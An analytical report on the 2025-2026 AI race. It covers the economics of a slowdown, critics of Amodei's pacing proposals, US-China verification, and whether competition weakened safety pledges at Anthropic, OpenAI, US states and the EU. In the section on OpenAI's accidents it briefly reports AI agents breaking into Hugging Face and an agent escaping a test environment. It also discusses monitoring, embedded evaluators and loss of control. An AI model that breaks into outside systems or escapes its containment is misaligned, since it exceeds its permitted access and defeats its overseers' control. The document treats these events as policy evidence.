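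A mild slowdown could plausibly save as much time as it loses by preventing accidents. If accidents delay a company by two months a year, a slowdown that prevented all of them would break even if it reduced the pace of progress by 17 percent, which by the square-root rule means using 31 percent less compute for research. To justify a 71 percent cut in compute on speed alone, accidents would have to cause more than five and a half months of delay a year.

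While OpenAI paused, Anthropic and Google could keep working, so the United States lost less time than OpenAI did. A rule that binds every American developer would slow all of them at once. Parrack's argument is therefore a good reason for a company to pace itself, but a weaker reason for the country to require all developers to do so.

An accident could slow the whole country if the government responded by stopping all AI developers. In June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, which were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The order did not necessarily stop research, but it suggests how bluntly officials might respond to a serious accident if they have no milder measures ready.

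Delays would also be the smallest part of the harm from a bad accident. Amodei estimates that a swarm of agents in control of the internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on people with no say in how fast the developer moved, so developers have less reason than the public to want a slower pace.

### Critics of the plan

Some critics think any slowdown would be ruinous. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) says a "nuclear-style freeze" would hand the advantage to Beijing. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons. Brose thinks the United States could always catch up in missiles during the Cold War by building them faster, but that better AI builds better AI, so a country could lose "a lead that is never recoverable."

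Amodei isn't proposing to stop AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." Brose's argument counts against slowing down after AI self-improvement has taken off, when even a short delay might leave the United States permanently behind. It counts less against slowing down before then, while the United States has more chips and Chinese companies still learn from American models. If self-improvement were too fast for a superpower to match, it would probably also be too fast for its developers to check, so the speed Brose's argument assumes would make both racing and losing more dangerous.

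Other critics doubt that a lead in models is worth so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated," because military strength also depends on factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. An article in Lawfare argues that the AI race has no finish line and that weapons developed in one country have usually spread quickly to others able to build them.

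If they are right, the United States has less to fear from a slowdown. Their argument is weakest for hacking, where a lag of a few months has coincided with large differences in ability, as in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. A government might be able to exploit such a difference before its rival caught up.

Many critics distrust the AI companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Amodei's argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take precautions. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and says the company only sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice. He also argues that by racing to set an example, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race.

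If companies arranged a slowdown among themselves, they would be acting much like a cartel, since competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Customers would have no way to tell whether safety or profit had determined the pace. Embedded evaluators help somewhat. In October Anthropic said that it could not veto the reports of the evaluators it had admitted, though it could require narrow redactions. But a company that admits evaluators by choice can also remove them, so a legal right of access would help more.

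Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Beijing could easily see this plan as containment. Chinese leaders have already objected to "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*. In a headline, the state-run Global Times called the American argument over a slowdown "not real conflict," which may suggest that China sees little difference between the two camps.

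### The September summit and the terms of a deal

Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September, less than two weeks after Amodei published his first essay. Few analysts expected much from the meeting. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought the two leaders might cooperate on the worst risks but not on a general slowdown.

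In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators across the American industry. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 didn't limit any weapons either, although the two governments signed the partial test ban that August.

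In November, days before Trump left for Shenzhen to meet Xi again, the Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centers and tightened other controls. Rhodium Group calls this the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

Anthropic argues that talks on safety are most likely to succeed if the United States has protected its compute advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept an arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to "throttle" China and use that threat to get a deal in which both sides slow down. The chip trade is the obvious place to apply such pressure.

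A threat of this kind works only if the United States is willing to withdraw it in return for cooperation. Amodei's plan is weak on this point, because he wants to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls." If China will face the same restrictions whether it slows down or not, the controls give it no reason to slow down. But selling China more chips would shrink the lead in compute that lets the United States slow down and still stay ahead. The United States could reduce that risk by selling the chips in stages and stopping if inspectors found violations.

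In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable slowdowns. Both countries might agree, for example, to slow down if AI systems could do most AI research on their own. Such a pact should be easier to sign because neither country would give up anything until the danger appeared, but by then the leading country would have more to lose by complying.

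China would also want to know whether an American commitment would last beyond the next election. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast. A law pacing AI development might therefore have more defenders at home than most overtures to China. However, the poll question didn't mention China, and some respondents might change their minds if they thought a slowdown would put China ahead.

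### What inspectors would have to verify

To verify a slowdown in the United States, inspectors would first need to know how much compute each company has and what the company uses it for. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish regular breakdowns of their compute use, with separate figures for serving customers, capabilities research and other research, and want independent auditors to confirm them.

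The hardest distinction to draw is between safety research and research that makes models more capable, since the same experiment can advance both. Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to draw it by requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors.

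A speed limit requires different evidence. Auditors would have to know when each model finished training and whether employees or other AI systems were using it for research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The date would be easy to check, but auditors would still have to separate AI research from ordinary programming across huge volumes of internal use. The government would also need its own tests of unreleased models, preferably with secret questions, to find out whether limits on compute were slowing progress.

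Under an agreement between countries, inspectors would also have to find the chips. Epoch AI used satellite images, among other evidence, in its estimate for Huawei's Inner Mongolian data center, and the top of its plausible range was about four times the bottom. A large training run could go undetected within that margin, so satellites can't replace inspectors on the ground or records of where every chip went. The count would have to include smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries.

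How thorough the inspectors must be depends on the agreement. Suppose both countries promise to stop frontier research, but one secretly keeps using 10 percent of its research compute. By the square-root rule, it would still move at 32 percent of full speed and gain almost four months of progress in a year. If the agreement instead let both use 25 percent, each would move at half speed. A cheater that secretly used another 10 percent would move at 59 percent and gain only about one month in a year. A slowdown is therefore less vulnerable to cheating than a complete stop, although the square-root rule may not hold for very small projects.

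Inspection creates a security risk, because someone who can see how a company trains its models can also learn how to copy them. This gives American and Chinese companies a reason to keep out inspectors from the other country. Measuring how much power a data center uses, or how its chips communicate, reveals less than reading its code but is also weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technology together.

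## Whether competition is lowering safety standards

If competitors are in a race to the bottom, rivalry should be causing safety standards to fall. If a company loosens a rule because the rule never worked, competition didn't cause the change. Since 2025, some standards have fallen and others have risen, and the companies and governments responsible have usually explained why.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

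The clearest evidence of decline is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy listed dangerous levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each would require. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic still recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but writes in its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

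Anthropic cites competition as the reason. If one developer paused and others did not, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its rivals. The commitments that can require a delay cover only models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. An April revision added that the company might also pause in other cases, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that statement.

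| Situation | Original policy | Policy in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay if needed, while it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Match or exceed them, delaying if needed |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | No fixed duty, but would "strongly consider pausing" |

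Anthropic relaxed its safety standard most for the case in which a pause would set it back most, when a careless rival is close behind. The basic race model predicts this, because a leader in that model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen." It lowered its standard because of what it expects other companies to do, and such expectations can start a race to the bottom before any company has behaved badly.

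The original pledge also had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed looser limits in an emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In a 2024 footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

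The last condition limits how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 3. If every company had the same clause and kept to it, none would be the first to weaken its safeguards or drop below a rival's. The clause is dangerous mainly when one developer has made no such promise, because all the others could then lower their safeguards almost to that developer's level.

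Both companies have loosened other rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI's 2025 revision made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the company's threshold for automated research, as long as overall progress stayed steady. It said the threshold was meant to catch runaway self-improvement and had been hard to define. Anthropic's disclosure rules have become stricter. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and has outsiders review some of these reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments," though he prefers that it do so openly rather than silently.

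### What accidents did to OpenAI's standards

In 2026, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from its 2025 clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped two weeks of training, put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold and began rewriting its safety framework. It did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. In September, the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the rating required stronger safeguards. That month it also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost," according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much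 smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The new monitoring alone adds a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research, the company would get 83 percent as much research from the same chips and, by the square-root rule, progress about 9 percent more slowly. That is much more than the 1 or 2 percent of costs that Scott Alexander estimated for safety laws, and OpenAI accepted it while competing with Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies.

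OpenAI has reason to advertise its sacrifices, and some of the news about its safety work was bad. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

In most race models, a disaster ends the game, so nobody learns from it. Real developers can have a frightening accident that does no irreparable damage, and then tighten their rules. This works only if such accidents come before a catastrophe and developers recognize them as warnings.

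Experts still consider competition one of the worst AI risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing changed. Their average estimate fell below 10 percent if practical safety measures were in place. These estimates are opinions, and they don't separate competition between companies from competition between states.

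### Washington's campaign against state laws

Governments also compete with each other, and the US government first tried to lower standards by overriding the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

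California had by then passed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, explain any significant change to it and report serious incidents within 15 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act followed that December. SB 53 is weaker than an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI and others warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state. So the fear of losing companies did lower the standard, but California could have lost them to other American states as much as to China.

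A law like SB 53, which enforces companies' own promises, also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, but it handles the law's requirements in separate documents and never cited the law as a reason.

Proposals in Congress have become steadily less hostile to state laws:

- In June 2026 a bipartisan draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
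- In July their FRONTIER Act would have required audits and incident reports nationwide, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes.
- In September Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Advocacy groups led by ARI (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards and warned against trading strong state laws for weak federal ones.
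- By December three serious bills were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

All three December bills, none of which has become law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

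The executive branch moved sooner. The administration had tried to strike down state rules in 2025, but a few months later it was imposing stricter controls of its own. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models that month suggested that refusing could harm a developer, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

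In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They were asking for a rule that would also bind their employers' competitors, as one would expect from people caught in a race to the bottom.

### Europe's delay

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

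The Commission said it was delaying the rules because companies couldn't comply while the technical standards were late, and the standards were late. It also presented the delay as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive. Because it gave both reasons, the delay is partial evidence of a race to the bottom. But the proposal kept the main duties for general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. Europe was therefore relaxing its rules for users of AI much more than its rules for frontier developers.

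### Testing "mutually assured deregulation"

Abiri argued in August 2025 that the United States and China each give up regulation for a lead that doesn't last. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

He is mostly right about leads. The United States has stayed ahead through 2026, but it has done so by making new advances while Chinese companies copied the old ones. If dropping a safety rule gave an American developer a one-time gain of one month, and its Chinese rival closed a tenth of the gap each month, only about nine days of that gain would remain after a year. If the rule instead slowed the developer's research permanently by 2 percent, removing it would eventually lengthen the lead by only about six days. A country therefore gets little lasting advantage from dropping a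 light rule, though it would get more from avoiding a heavy one.

The record gives less support to the claim that both sides are deregulating. China dropped a general AI law from its 2025 legislative plan after including one in the two previous years, but it kept its reviews of public chatbots and added labeling rules in September 2025. The United States loosened its approach in 2025 and tightened it in 2026. If each country were giving up safeguards in response to the other, Chinese rules should have weakened after the United States loosened its approach, and American rules should not have become stricter while China was still only months behind.

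### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top." A company adopts a responsible practice and shows it can still succeed. Talented people then choose that company, and its competitors copy the practice to avoid losing them. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. Customers and the press can have the same effect. He thinks this works best when the responsible company is in the lead, though he admits leading also speeds up the field.

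The history of safety frameworks gives his account some outside support. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such frameworks before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to that request as much as to Anthropic.

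Embedded evaluators raise the same difficulty. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The order of events fits Amodei's mechanism, but it also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI was responding to a recent series of frightening accidents and to White House requests for similar steps from the whole industry.

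Anthropic's own policy shows a limit of the race to the top. The company promises "a significant effort" to catch up if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. A race to the top can therefore spread inexpensive safeguards quickly without leading companies to pause.

It also seems to work poorly in lobbying. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. Amodei later outlined stricter proposals, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they were poorly received outside the company.

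On the day Amodei's November essay came out, OpenAI published a proposal in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Rival companies may well compete to sound responsible, but OpenAI gives up nothing by making a proposal this vague.

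### Why strict markets sometimes pull standards up

The race to the top is better documented in trade. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect," named after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. California's market was too large for carmakers to abandon, so they met its limits. Federal law let other states copy the limits, and more than a dozen did. German carmakers, which had learned to build cleaner cars for American buyers, then supported stricter rules in Europe that their French and Italian competitors were less ready to meet.

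Several conditions made this possible. The market was too big for carmakers to leave, and the rule applied to every car sold there, so a company couldn't escape it by moving its factory. Making one clean model was often cheaper than making two versions. Companies that had already paid to comply gained from extending the rule to others. Where a business can change its legal home without losing customers, competition can loosen rules instead, as when American states competed to attract companies with permissive corporate law.

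Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found a similar pattern across 108 countries in *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006). Companies were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, if their country exported to places where many companies had already adopted it. Trade spread the buyers' standards, so exporting to a country with lax standards didn't have the same effect.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training a separate model for each market would be extremely expensive, so a rule about how a developer trains or tests its model tends to cover every copy. Filters are easier to vary by country. OpenAI has published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But OpenAI says in it that some of its voluntary practices already went beyond the law, so the document is better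 evidence that laws make companies write down their standards than that laws raise them. Developers' responses to the EU's code also show how much influence a big market can have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Loss of control is harder to prevent this way, because a system can escape its developer's computers before anyone sells it. California can regulate that stage because most leading American developers are based there. It has little power over Chinese companies that publish their model weights for free and don't need Californian customers. A national government can also end the effect. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions revoking California's permission to enforce several of its newer vehicle rules, and an override of state AI laws would likewise stop California from enforcing SB 53.

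### Other companies or China?

When companies explain why they weakened their pledges, they mostly blame one another. Anthropic refers to "competitors" and OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI developer." Either term could include DeepSeek or Moonshot, but both companies' clauses apply whatever country the rival comes from. Anthropic mentions a race to the bottom between countries only when it recommends that countries harmonize their rules.

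An American law can bind American companies without China's consent. In Gan's model of three American developers, a common rule reduced the risk far more than one company's restraint did. If Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because of competition from OpenAI, Google and xAI, Congress could remove much of that pressure by holding all four companies to the same rule. Only the pressure from Chinese developers would require foreign cooperation or a large enough lead over them.

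American officials, by contrast, mostly blame China, but there are reasons to doubt that China is the main cause of their policies. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules on things like hiring software, which have little to do with who builds the best model. Trump also signed his order against state laws within days of agreeing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese customers. If the race was close enough to justify overriding California, letting China buy the compute it lacked seems inconsistent. The administration answers that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that argument requires more confidence in the American lead than the administration showed when it warned about state laws.

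The timing supports the same conclusion. China was a close rival in both 2025 and 2026, but the evidence of danger grew as models became much better at hacking and OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict a shift toward restraint as that evidence grew, even if the rival stayed the same.

Competition with China seems to have more influence on proposals to slow development. Trump and Johnson both cited China in opposing a slowdown, though they accepted some guardrails or audits, and neither country has legally limited the pace of frontier AI. Such limits would reduce a country's lead far more than tests and audits do, so fear of China may be a real cause of opposition to limits but mostly a justification for opposing other safety measures. The claim that competition with China inevitably lowers safety standards would face a harder test if a Chinese company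 released the world's best model. It would be difficult to defend if American officials then kept their audits and release controls.
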